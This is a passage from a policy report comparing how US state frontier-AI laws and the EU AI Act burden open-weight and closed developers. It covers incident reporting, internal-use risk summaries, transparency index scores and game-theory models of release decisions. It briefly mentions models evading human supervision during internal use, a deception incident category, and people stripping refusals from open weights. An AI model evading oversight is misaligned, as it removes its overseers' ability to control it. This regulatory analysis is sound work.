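The duty to report incidents falls mostly on closed developers because they have logs of what customers asked and may notice an attack in progress. The state deadlines run from what the developer has learned, and the incident provisions do not require anyone to monitor a model after release, so an open developer that doesn't know of an incident has nothing to report. Over several years, the official totals could make closed models look more dangerous only because they were monitored. Members of the public can also file reports in all three states, which helps somewhat, but a victim of a cyberattack may not know which model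 the attacker used.

The definition also fits open models badly. The deception category would rarely apply to a copy running on a stranger's computer, because there is no developer monitoring to evade. "Unauthorized" modification is hard to interpret when the developer has invited everyone to modify the weights. A permissive licence authorises nearly every modification, but if the licence forbids certain uses, as the one for Muse Spark Open does, altering the model for a forbidden purpose is arguably unauthorised. The developer with the stricter licence would then have more to report.

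New York's law also says that it does not prevent a large developer from arguing that someone else is responsible for a harm. This could help an open developer if a criminal has altered its model, but it does not remove the developer's duty to report.

The EU Act expects more effort. Developers of systemic-risk models must keep track of serious incidents, document them and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The code of practice sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Keeping track of incidents is much easier for a developer with central control of the model. The code also suggests other methods, such as reading news reports and research papers and giving users a way to report problems. An open developer can do these things, but it will still miss incidents that nobody reports.

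### Risks from internal use

A model can be dangerous before anyone outside the company uses it. For example, staff may let it write code on the company's own systems, where it could evade human supervision. Large developers in all three states must therefore send the authorities a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. A California developer can specify another reasonable schedule in writing, while developers in New York and Illinois need the authority's agreement.

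The summaries are confidential, so the duty is unlikely to affect competition much. It applies equally to open and closed developers, since each controls its own copy of the model and knows how its staff use it. If closed developers keep their best models in-house for longer, as Epoch AI's remarks on unreleased systems suggest, they will have more internal use to assess.

Outsiders cannot check these summaries even when the weights are public, because the danger depends on how the company used the model. Employees are the people most likely to notice a false summary. California and Illinois protect staff who handle safety incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation, and require large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports.

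### Securing unreleased weights

The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by outsiders or its own staff. The developer publishes this description but can remove details that would help a thief. The states do not specify how good the security must be, but a large developer must follow the practices it describes.

The word "unreleased" makes this a heavier duty for closed developers. A closed developer has to protect a model for as long as it keeps the weights, while an open developer's duty ends when it publishes them, because there is nothing left to steal. The EU code has the same limit, and it exempts a developer from the duty entirely if its model is less capable than one anybody can already download.

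Before release, an open developer needs the same protection against leaks as a closed one. If its model leaked during testing, the developer would lose the chance to fix it or decide against publishing it.

### Technical documentation

The EU requires a developer to keep technical documentation on its model's design, training process, data, computation and energy use, and to give it to the AI Office on request. The three state laws have no equivalent. The EU also requires the developer to give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. Under the code of practice, the developer should normally answer these companies' requests for more information within 14 days.

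For models without systemic risk, documentation duties fall mainly on closed developers and on open-weight developers whose licences are too restrictive to qualify for the open-source exemption.

When a model poses systemic risk, disclosure becomes harder for open developers than for closed ones. A closed developer knows who its business customers are and can send them documents under a confidentiality agreement. An open developer may have thousands of users it has never dealt with. The practical solution is to publish the customer documentation for everyone, including rivals. This tells rivals little new about the model's architecture, because anyone who downloads the weights can already see most of it. The more sensitive file, about training, still goes only to the authority.

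### The training-data summary

The EU requires both open-source and closed developers to publish a summary of their training data, using a template that the Commission issued in July 2025. Developers must list the main public datasets and the types of private data they used, among other things. For material copied from the web, they must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken, with a lower requirement for small companies. They do not have to list every document.

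California has a separate law on training data, which also covers systems much less advanced than frontier models. According to the legislative digest that GovBuddy reproduces, developers of generative AI systems released to Californians since January 1, 2022 had to post documentation about their training data by January 1, 2026. They must do the same before each later release or substantial modification. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model and releases the result can therefore have a duty under this law even though it has none under SB 53.

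A rival might learn of a useful data source from these summaries, and a copyright owner such as a publisher might learn that a developer copied its website. This risk is similar for open and closed developers because releasing a model normally reveals little about its training data. A developer that already publishes its full training data, as Ai2 does for OLMo, has little extra work. However, if a court later objected to some of the data, a closed developer could withdraw its model, while an open developer could not recall the copies others had downloaded.

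### SB 1047 and the shutdown problem

Current state laws omit some duties that open developers would have found much harder to meet. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53.

California's SB 1047, formally the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have required developers, before starting a model's initial training, to be able to shut the model down fully and promptly. This requirement was compatible with open weights because the bill's definition of a full shutdown covered only training and the copies and derivatives that the developer controlled, so a developer would not have had to switch off a copy on a stranger's computer.

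Responsibility for derivatives was the more serious problem. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the developer's written safety protocol had to address the possibility that someone could modify the model, or use it to create another, in a way that might cause critical harm. Anyone who fine-tuned the model with less than $10 million of computing had no duties under the bill, so the original developer had to plan for all modifications below that amount, including those that stop the model from refusing requests. The developer would have been liable only if its own actions caused or materially enabled the harm. Courts would probably have asked whether the criminal could have done the same thing without the model.

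Open developers complained that they would be liable for other people's conduct. *Controversial California AI safety bill raises concerns about future of open-source products* (Miller, 2024) reported that developers and their financial backers considered this unreasonable for people who were not seeking a profit and could not control how customers used their technology. New America's *What U.S. Policymakers Should Know about California’s and Colorado’s AI Legislation* warned that developers might respond by sharing fewer models, leaving the industry more closed and less competitive. Because the bill was vetoed, nobody can test these predictions. The worry about derivatives had a firmer basis in the bill than the worry about shutdown.

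SB 1047 would have placed some duties on operators of computer clusters rather than on developers. According to the California State Assembly's analysis, these operators would have had to know their customers and be able to shut down resources used to train an advanced model. Operators have control over training whether or not the developer later publishes the weights.

In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models. He also asked three scholars to lead a study, which was published as *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The report recommended a "trust but verify" approach built on published information, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and reports of harm. In SB 53's findings, the legislature endorsed the report's principles and repeated its claim that transparency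 can help competition.

SB 53 dropped the shutdown requirement, the protocol for derivatives and the duties of cluster operators, and requires the framework, the release report and the confidential reports instead. A developer must describe how it manages risk and follow that description, but SB 53 does not prohibit releasing a dangerous model. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that earlier proposals also included third-party audits, which Illinois has since revived. SB 53 is far easier for open developers to accept, largely because it requires less of everyone.

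### Should duties follow knowledge and control?

Slater (2026) argues in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that obligations should depend on what someone actually knows and controls, and that the law should not broadly require developers to monitor and control what others do downstream. He does not want to exempt open technology from regulation. Safety testing and documentation, for instance, are within open developers' control.

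His main example is a 2025 California law that covers operating systems rather than AI models. It requires providers to ask for a user's age when the user sets up an account, and to pass an age range to applications. Apple and Microsoft can do this because they run account systems, but volunteers who maintain a version of Linux, the free operating system, may not have one. The law also seemed to make people who had contributed a piece of code responsible for compliance.

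Open-source groups objected, and legislators wrote a new bill, AB 1856, which excludes anyone who distributes an operating system or application under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Linuxiac's *California’s Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact* reports that the bill passed the Senate 40–0 and the Assembly 69–0 in August 2026. EFF, a digital-rights group, withdrew its opposition to the bill, though it still objects to the original age law. It had asked what happens when a company builds an open-source system into a commercial product. Slater's principle suggests that the company should have the duty if it controls the accounts.

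The same reasoning supports SB 53's approach of not holding open developers responsible for every derivative. It also suggests giving duties to companies that host other people's models, because they can see requests and cut off customers. New York's law currently places no duties on companies that only host models, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

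The principle is less helpful when no suitable party knows how a model is being used or can control it. Suppose a start-up publishes a model, a hobbyist removes its refusals and posts the new version on a website, and a user downloads that version to a private machine. The start-up does not know about the user. The hobbyist knows what he changed, but not who has the new version. The website's operator can delete the page, but not the downloaded copy. Only the user knows how the model is being used and can stop it, and a duty to report is useless if the user wants to build a weapon.

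Despite this sort of gap, the age law achieves most of its purpose if most people use systems that collect an age, even though some teenagers run Linux. But one uncovered user may be enough to cause a catastrophe, and a person with bad intentions will look for the uncovered version. A legislature that follows Slater's principle after release has to either accept the remaining risk or deal with it before release.

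Addressing the risk of modification before release is consistent with the principle. The developer has full control until it publishes the weights, and it can foresee that people will modify them, so it is fair to ask it to test the effects of such changes. It should not have to promise to supervise users it will never meet. Some models may still be too dangerous to publish, and the principle does not determine which ones.

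Atkinson (2025), in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, argues for a stricter approach in which the law would hold open-source generative AI to the same standards as proprietary systems, with a narrow safe harbour for genuine non-commercial research. This would stop a company from escaping accountability simply by giving up control. But an open developer often could not perform the same duties as a closed one after release. Requiring the same standard of safety at release seems more workable, even if an open developer has to do more testing to meet it.

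### The duties compared

The table shows whether each duty is harder for open or closed developers, assuming both are large enough for it to apply. It compares the work required and the loss of secrecy, but not financial cost.

| Duty | Who receives it, and when | Heavier for | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Public; annual review, with material changes published within 30 days | Open | Fewer safeguards work after release |
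| Release report: basic facts | Public; by the time of release | Neither | The facts are simple and mostly public already |
| Release report: risk summaries | Public; by the time of release | Open | The developer must foresee modifications and cannot correct released copies |
| Incident reports, state laws | Authority, in confidence; 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Closed | A host sees more incidents |
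| Incident tracking, EU | AI Office; 2 to 15 days under the code | Open | The developer must look for incidents without seeing use |
| Internal-use summaries | Authority, in confidence; normally every three months | Neither | Each developer controls its own internal use |
| Security of unreleased weights | Public description in the framework; protection continues until release | Closed | Publishing the weights ends the duty |
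| Technical documentation, no systemic risk | AI Office on request, and customers | Closed | Qualifying open-source models are exempt |
| Technical documentation, systemic risk | AI Office on request, and customers | Open | Unknown users make confidential sharing impractical |
| Training-data summary | Public; by the time of release | Neither | Both usually keep their data private |

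## How much open and closed developers disclose now

Developers have so far decided mostly for themselves what to publish, and their choices show which legal duties would make new information public. Open developers disclose more than closed ones on average, but the best-known open developers disclose much less than their closed rivals about risks and safeguards, the main subjects of the state laws.

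### What the weights reveal

*Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), distinguishes openness from transparency, though people often treat them as the same thing. A model is open if anyone can download its weights, and a company is transparent if it tells the public a lot about its practices.

Someone who downloads the weights can count the parameters, see the architecture and test how the model behaves. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) credits the release of DeepSeek-R1 with enabling independent safety research on a model near the frontier. But the weights contain no record of which websites the developer copied for training data, what its staff found when they tested for dangerous abilities, or why it decided the model was safe enough to release.

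Outsiders can sometimes estimate the training computation. A common rule of thumb for language models is

C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it was trained on. With 100 billion such parameters and 20 trillion tokens, training would have taken about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the EU threshold and well below the state one. The download supplies N, but only the developer can supply D. The estimate can also miss much of the computation from later stages of training.

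### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The most detailed comparison of what AI companies disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. The third edition, from December 2025, appears to be still the latest. For it, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point:

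- 34 "upstream" indicators cover what went into the model, such as data, human labour and computation.
- 30 "model" indicators cover its architecture, abilities, risks, safeguards and release.
- 36 "downstream" indicators cover what happens afterwards, such as how many people use the model and how the company enforces its rules on use.

The researchers contacted 23 companies, and seven agreed to write a report on their flagship model as of May 2025. The researchers compiled reports for six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 89% of the time, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then correct or add to the record, and their changes raised the average score by almost ten points.

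| Developer | Flagship model | Weights | Report written by | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | Open | Company | 95 |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | Closed | Company | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Jamba 1.6 | Open | Company | 66 |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | Closed | Researchers | 46 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | Company | 41 |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | Closed | Company | 39 |
| OpenAI | o3 | Closed | Company | 35 |
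| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | Researchers | 32 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Open | Company | 31 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Open | Researchers | 26 |
| Mistral | Medium 3 | Closed | Researchers | 18 |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |
| xAI | Grok 3 | Closed | Researchers | 14 |

The mean score was 41 out of 100, with the five open developers averaging 50 and the eight closed ones 35. Most of the difference was on the upstream indicators, where the open developers averaged between 14 and 15 points out of 34 and the closed ones fewer than 6. The open developers also averaged more on the model indicators, with 17.4 points out of 30 compared with 11.5. Both groups averaged about 18 out of 36 on the downstream indicators.

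Open developers lead partly because they publish their models' weights, which earns a point in itself and leaves little reason to be secretive about a model's size and architecture. On the four indicators for basic information about the model, open developers averaged 3.2 points and closed developers averaged 0.5.

IBM accounts for much of the remaining gap. Without it, the open average falls to 39, only four points above the closed average. Among the five open developers, IBM and AI21 Labs average 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, which Wan and colleagues consider the most influential, average 30.

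### Business model, size and country

A company's score is more closely related to who its customers are than to whether it releases its models openly. IBM, AI21 Labs, Writer and Amazon, which sell mainly to other businesses, average 68. Among the other nine companies, the three open developers average 30 and the six closed ones 28. Wan and colleagues suggest that businesses building on a model want to know more about it than ordinary consumers do because they take on some of its risks.

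The top scorers also had less to keep secret, and their models are not the ones that frontier laws target. IBM estimated the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, and Writer put its own at $7–8 million. AI21 Labs reported in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations, less than a hundredth of the state threshold. According to the index, the developers whose models probably used the most computation were also the most secretive about it.

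Both Chinese companies in the sample are open developers, so the effect of country on their disclosure cannot be separated from the effect of openness. The researchers searched mostly in English and may have missed some disclosures, even though a Chinese speaker did an extra round of searching.

Companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, against 25 for the rest, so a score partly reflects how much effort a company put into the exercise. Some of the information was new to the public and came only from the company. Open developers were ahead in both groups, so this difference doesn't explain their lead.

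The index measures disclosure, not safety, so IBM's score of 95 is not evidence that Granite is safer than Claude. A company gets the same point whether the risk evaluation it publishes is alarming or reassuring. Publishing an organisation chart counts as much as publishing a risk evaluation, and a company can sometimes get a point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming who has it.

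### Leading open and closed developers compared

For frontier rules, it is more useful to compare fewer companies. The table below compares the three influential open developers (Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta) with four large closed ones (Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI). It leaves out the three companies at the top of the index, which sell mainly to other businesses, and the three at the bottom. Each figure is the share of available points the group earned.

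| Subject | Three open developers | Four closed developers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic information about the model | 75% | 6% |
| Training computation, including energy and hardware | 26% | 6% |
| How the developer acquired its data | 22% | 21% |
| Risks | 13% | 45% |
| Safeguards in the model | 7% | 65% |
| Monitoring after release | 10% | 57% |
| Usage data | 0% | 25% |
| All 100 indicators | 30% | 40% |

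The open developers lose their advantage here, and the closed companies score higher overall. With only seven companies, one unusual firm can change a figure a lot (Anthropic earned three of the closed group's five points for usage data). But the differences on safeguards and monitoring don't depend on one firm, because each of the four closed companies scored higher on both subjects than any of the three open ones.

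A closed company has commercial reasons to describe its safeguards, since its customers rely on them. It also has more safeguards to describe, because it runs the filters and watches for abuse. This difference excuses the gap in disclosure about monitoring more than the gap about safeguards, because the safeguard indicators concern measures built into the model after its initial training. An open developer can also take such measures and publish evidence of how well they work.

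### Safeguards in open-weight models

Users will find it harder to undo the removal of dangerous material from training data than to undo a filter that runs beside the model. But outsiders would learn little from a developer's statement that it filtered its data. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of biological risks, but also a test on OpenAI's gpt-oss in which it was ineffective. They find the results hard to compare, partly because model documentation often omits how much data the developer removed and how much computation it used for filtering. Requiring developers to disclose those two numbers would be more useful than requiring only a description of their "approach".

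### The 2023 and 2024 editions

The first edition of the index, in October 2023, covered ten developers. The average score was 37, and Meta had the highest, 54. The scores were based on public information, as were those of six companies in 2025.

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in May 2024, used the same indicators as the 2023 index but drew on reports requested from companies. Fourteen companies submitted reports, and on average each released new information on about 17 indicators. The mean score rose to 58 and the top score to 85. Open developers still led, but by less than in 2023.

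The fall from 58 to 41 in 2025 may partly reflect changes to the test and the sample. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and several of the others became stricter. The four companies that joined the sample all scored in the bottom half.

Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, and OpenAI stopped naming the company that supplied its computing. Mistral's score fell from 55 to 18, and it lost all its upstream points. Its flagship's change from an open-weight model to a closed one may have contributed. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 even though it was still releasing weights. It had published a detailed technical report on Llama 2 but published none for Llama 4.

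The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. This is a fairly good argument for legal duties to disclose, since a voluntary index can embarrass a company but can't require it to disclose anything.

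All these scores predate California's SB 53 and the EU's power to impose fines, so they are a baseline for judging the laws. No later edition is available yet for comparison.

### Which duties would add information

A disclosure duty is most useful when developers don't volunteer the information and outsiders can't find it. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) found that outside evaluators cover bias and harmful content more rigorously than developers do. But only developers can report authoritatively on where their data came from, what a model cost and what infrastructure they trained it on.

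For open developers, the most informative duties are the safety framework and the summaries of risk assessments. Anyone can test a downloaded model for dangerous abilities, but testing will not show whether the developer had found them before releasing it. However, a model the size of Kimi K2.5 is too small to trigger either duty. Open developers have also been slower to accept the EU's voluntary code. When Wan and colleagues finished their work, IBM was the only one of the five open developers to have signed it, while seven of the eight closed developers had signed at least part.

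The biggest gaps in what closed developers disclose are model size and training computation, which neither the state laws nor the EU Act makes public. Google told the researchers that a computation figure, together with the parameter count and a data summary, could help competitors work out its methods. Anthropic gave a similar commercial reason for withholding information on 27 indicators. The objection is reasonable for exact numbers, but the public mainly needs to know whether a model is above or below a legal threshold. A developer could state that for each new model without giving the amount.

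Open and closed developers disclose about equally little about their training data. Of the 13 companies, only IBM named its sources of licensed data. The EU's public summary should therefore add information about both groups, and Wan and colleagues expected it to raise scores in later editions. No company disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests used to measure its model's abilities. A model trained on the answers can score well without being especially capable, so requiring developers to report the overlap would make published results easier to trust. This requirement might matter more for open-weight models if, as Epoch AI suspects, their developers tune them more heavily for public tests.

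Usage is harder to regulate, because nobody can count what people do with private copies of a model. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts*, a nonprofit's review of 13 providers, found that companies hosting their own services can track how people use their models without compromising privacy, but that guidance on reporting the effects of open models is difficult to put into practice. But DeepSeek and Alibaba, which publish weights, also run hosted services. The index asked only about channels for which a company has data, so they could have reported on those services but didn't. A sensible reporting duty would cover the services a developer runs itself and require companies that host other people's models to report on the rest.

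## Economic models of how rules change the decision to release weights

Some duties are harder for open developers and others for closed ones, but the difference changes a release decision only if it is big enough. A company that publishes its weights gives up revenue it could earn by charging for access. Several researchers have modelled this choice with game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each party's best decision depends on what the others do. Nobody has fitted these models to market data, so their numbers illustrate how incentives interact and don't predict how any particular company will behave.

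### When a rule makes opening worthwhile

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-player game to study a law that spares developers some cost if their models are open enough, as the EU's open-source exemption does. A developer makes a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it to a particular job, such as legal research. The two first bargain over how to divide the revenue. The developer then chooses how open to make the model, and the specialist decides how much to improve it.

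| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| α₀ | The model's performance before the specialist improves it |
| α₁ | Its performance afterwards, which also equals the total revenue from sales |
| ω | The openness the developer chooses, from 0 to 1 |
| θ | The openness at which the law treats a model as open |
| p | The cost the law imposes on a developer whose model falls short of θ |
| δ | The developer's share of revenue from a closed model |
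| ε | The reputational reward for openness, per unit of performance |
| c | The cost of running the model, per unit of performance |

The developer's payoff is

U_G = [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p,

where the last term applies only if ω < θ. The part in square brackets is the developer's income, which shifts from sales to reputation as the model becomes more open. The term α₀ω is the cost of preparing an open release, including documentation and safety work. The next term is the cost of running the model for customers, which falls as users start to run it themselves.

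The specialist's payoff is

U_D = [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω.

The specialist keeps the revenue the developer does not take, and pays to improve and run the model. The improvement cost is divided by ω, the model's degree of openness, so an open model is cheap to improve and a nearly closed one is almost impossible to improve.

To see when opening pays, compare the developer's payoff at two levels of openness. If ω is almost zero, the model is closed and the developer gets

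(δ − c)α₁ − p.

(In this game, an ω of exactly zero means not releasing the model at all.) If the developer opens just enough to meet the threshold, it avoids p and gets

[εθ + δ(1 − θ)]α₁ − α₀θ − cα₁(1 − θ).

The second payoff is at least as large as the first when

p ≥ θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁.

The right-hand side is the net loss from releasing the weights. The developer loses sales revenue and pays for the release, but gains some reputation and saves some running costs. A stricter threshold increases this loss, so the law has to impose a higher cost on closed models to make release worthwhile.

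The developer opens when the cost p is above the cutoff. Qiu and colleagues write that the developer complies "below" the curve where the two payoffs are equal and stays closed "above" it, which can give the opposite impression. Their wording is correct on a graph with θ on the vertical axis, where a lower point means an easier threshold for the same cost.

### Weak and strong models

Suppose that θ = 0.5, δ = 0.5, ε = 0.15 and c = 0.01, and that the specialist barely improves the model, so α₁ ≈ α₀. The cutoff is then

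0.5 × (0.5 + 1 − 0.15 − 0.01) × α₀ = 0.67α₀.

The law must impose a cost of about 0.067 for a weak model with α₀ = 0.1, and 0.67 for a model ten times stronger.

With these numbers, a developer that was free to withdraw would do so before the cost reached the cutoff for opening. The closed developer of the strong model earns 0.5 in revenue and spends 0.01 on running it, so it would lose money once the cost passed 0.49. At the cutoff of 0.67, it would lose 0.18 whether it stayed closed or opened. The same is true of the weak model at a tenth of the scale.

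The trouble comes from treating α₁ as fixed. In the full game, the specialist improves an open model more than a closed one, and its best choice is

α₁ = α₀ + ω[1 − δ(1 − ω) − cω]/2.

At ω = 0.5 this adds about 0.19 to the performance of either model. The weak model's performance nearly triples, from 0.10 to 0.29, and its developer earns 0.042 by opening, compared with 0.049 − p by staying closed. A cost p of only 0.007, about a ninth of the simple cutoff, is now enough to make the developer open the model. The strong model improves only from 1 to 1.19. Its developer would still lose 0.12 by opening, so it stays closed until the cost reaches 0.49 and then withdraws.

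The share δ isn't fixed either, because the two players bargain with the law in mind. A new split can keep a strong model's developer in the market when an even split would drive it out. The simple cutoff therefore helps show which forces matter, but it isn't useful for estimating how large p must be.

In the full game, strong models are still harder to open than weak ones, partly because the charge for opening, α₀ω, is assumed to rise in proportion to performance. For the strong model the charge is 0.5, half of what the closed version earns. This seems far too high for documentation, although a thorough safety assessment before release could be expensive. Without the charge, the strong developer would open its model at a cost of about 0.11, and the weak developer would open its model even without a law. Strong models would still be harder to open than weak ones, but the claim that the strong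 developer would rather withdraw than open would no longer hold.

### Rules that cover open and closed models alike

The game assumes that opening a model removes the cost p. For frontier models this is mostly untrue, since the state laws cover open weights and the EU exemption no longer applies. If an open developer also has to pay, only the difference matters, and the condition becomes

p(closed) − p(open) ≥ θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁.

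When the two costs are equal, the left-hand side is zero and the law gives developers no reason to release their weights. The left-hand side can be negative where compliance is harder for open developers, as with summaries of catastrophic risk. A developer that was almost indifferent might then keep its weights private. But compliance costs are probably small compared with the revenue of a successful frontier model, so the effect should be weak for large companies. It could be stronger for a start-up with little revenue.

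The federal review, as officials first described it, exempted open models, so it is closer to the game. But avoiding a delay of up to 30 days would rarely be worth giving up most of the income from a leading closed model.

### Mutual gain, transfer and pure loss

Qiu and colleagues find three possible outcomes when a law rewards openness. In the best case, both the developer and the specialist gain. In one example, a weak model (α₀ = 0.1) stays closed without a law, and the two earn about 0.048 each. A law with θ = 0.6 and a penalty of p = 0.05 makes the developer open the model, so it pays no penalty. The specialist then improves the model's performance to 0.27, and the developer earns 0.058 and the specialist 0.109.

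The developer and the specialist need the law to reach a result they both prefer because they agree on how to split revenue before the developer chooses how open to be. Under the law, the developer gets 97% of the revenue from the closed part of the model. Without the law, a developer with that share would stay closed and earn 0.092, leaving the specialist with about 0.003, so the specialist would reject the split. The law cuts the developer's payoff from staying closed to 0.042, so the developer does better by opening and the specialist can accept the split.

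With stronger models, a law can transfer money from the developer to the specialist. The developer opens and loses sales, while the specialist gets a model that is cheaper to improve. Qiu and colleagues compare this with Meta's Llama models, which outsiders turned into derivatives such as Vicuna and Alpaca while Meta gave up licence revenue. (Meta did this voluntarily, so the example illustrates the transfer and not the effect of a law.)

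In the third case, the developer keeps the model closed and pays the cost. Performance doesn't improve, and the developer bargains for a larger share of revenue, so the specialist bears some of the cost. If the threshold and the cost are both very high, the developer withdraws and neither it nor the specialist earns anything. Qiu and colleagues therefore suggest adjusting the cost to a model's performance, so that developers of strong models don't treat it as a business expense.

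A closed frontier developer under the state laws is in roughly this third position, since it pays to comply and has no reason to open its models. But "pure loss" counts only the two companies' payoffs. The game assigns no value to informing the public or a regulator, which is the main purpose of disclosure laws. It also treats openness as good in itself and leaves out harm from misuse.

### How an openness mandate can raise prices

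Xu and colleagues examine how a law requiring openness affects prices. The November 2026 version of their paper describes a two-period game. In the first period, an incumbent developer sells access to its model to a deployer, a company such as Notion that builds a product on it. The incumbent chooses a high or low fee and a level of openness. In the second, a rival offers another model at the low fee, and the deployer decides whether to switch.

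Openness here means public information and tools that make a model easier to adapt, such as weights, code and instructions for fine-tuning. It encourages the deployer to do more with the incumbent's model. Some of this material also helps the deployer adapt the rival's model later, for example if both models work with the same fine-tuning software. The deployer also learns from experience how the incumbent's model behaves and where it fails, but in the basic game this knowledge is useless with any other model.

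Let Q₁ be how much the deployer invests in and uses the model in the first period, and k how strongly it learns from that use. In the second period, experience divides the cost of adapting the incumbent's model by 1 + kQ₁. The incumbent's earlier openness, η₁, divides the cost of adapting the rival's model by 1 + η₁. The two offers are otherwise equal, so the deployer stays with the incumbent if

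kQ₁ ≥ η₁.

In the paper's main example, the amount of first-period use is

Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(R − w₁)/2,

where R is the deployer's revenue per unit of use and w₁ is the fee. A lower fee increases use, and so learning, without helping the rival. More openness also increases use, but it helps the rival more.

The incumbent has three sensible strategies, which Xu and colleagues call Harvest, Defend and Dominate. The table applies their formulas to the example, in which R = 5, the high fee is 2.5, the low fee is 0.5, and openness can be at most 1.5.

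| Strategy | Strength of learning, k | First fee | Openness | Deployer's second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | Up to 0.192 | 2.5 | 1.5 | Rival's |
| Defend | 0.192 to 0.237 | 2.5 | 0.32 to 0.42 | Incumbent's |
| Dominate | 0.237 to 0.267 | 0.5 | 1.14 to 1.5 | Incumbent's |

When learning is weak, keeping the deployer would cost the incumbent too much, so the incumbent opens its model fully, charges a high fee and lets the deployer leave. When learning is somewhat stronger, the incumbent sharply restricts openness to make switching harder. When learning is stronger still, a low fee becomes a good investment because the deployer uses the model heavily and gains so much experience that it stays even if the incumbent is fairly open.

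Now suppose a law requires full openness. An incumbent that was already fully open changes nothing. One that was restricting openness at the high fee has to stop, which raises welfare. An incumbent that was charging the low fee can no longer keep the deployer, so it has no reason to charge so little and switches to the high fee. At k = 0.26, the formulas give these results:

| | Without the mandate | With the mandate |
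|---|---|---|
| Openness | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| First fee | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Use in the first period | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Use in the second period | 13.6 | 14.1 |
| Total welfare | 158.7 | 154.2 |

Welfare here is the profit of both developers and the deployer, plus the benefit to users. The law increases openness by only 6%, but the fee becomes five times as high and first-period use falls by more than 40%. The deployer gains in the second period because the rival's model is now easier to adapt, but not enough to offset the loss. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

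In this example, the mandate lowers welfare only when k is between about 0.257 and 0.267, the top of the range the game covers. For every lower value, it raises welfare or leaves it unchanged. The trap also depends on experience with one model being almost useless with another. When Xu and colleagues let some learning carry over to the rival's model, the trap disappeared once the coefficient for this learning exceeded about 0.005. In a similar example, adding a running cost equal to 5% of the deployer's revenue per unit turned the welfare loss at k = 0.26 into a gain.

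Limiting the incumbent to two fees also matters, because an incumbent that could choose any fee might raise it by much less than a factor of five. Xu and colleagues list continuous fees among the extensions they have not yet studied.

### Public information and confidential reports

The openness trap concerns information that other companies can reuse. A report sent only to California's Office of Emergency Services or the EU's AI Office does not make a rival's model easier to adapt, unless it leaks. Xu and colleagues draw this distinction, but they don't claim to have shown that confidential disclosure would avoid the trap or raise welfare.

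The openness trap depends on disclosures that help customers move their products to another model, such as a public list of the weights' technical details and the best fine-tuning methods. Even the public documents that current laws require, such as safety frameworks, mostly don't provide that help. The openness trap is therefore not a sound argument against SB 53's incident reports or risk summaries.

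The trap is also hard to apply to a law that forced a company to publish its weights. The incumbent in the game controls the price of using its model, as Alibaba does on its own cloud service. But once the weights are public, the deployer can run the model itself, and other companies can host it for a lower fee if the licence allows it. Xu and colleagues leave out both possibilities. Competition between hosts could prevent the price rise that produces the trap, although it would also reduce the incumbent's reason to build the model.

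### Safety rules for one link in the chain

Neither game deals with safety. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, use a similar pair of players to ask whether a safety rule should apply to the developer, to the specialist or to both. The developer first brings the model to safety level β₀, and the specialist can then raise it to β₁. Customers pay more for a safer product. In the simplest version, the payoffs are

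developer: δβ₁ − β₀²

specialist: (1 − δ)β₁ − (β₁ − β₀)².

If the developer and the specialist split the revenue evenly, δ = 0.5. Each extra unit of safety then earns the developer 0.5 and costs it 2β₀, so the developer stops adding safety at β₀ = 0.25. The specialist faces the same trade-off and adds another 0.25. With no law, the product has a safety level of 0.5.

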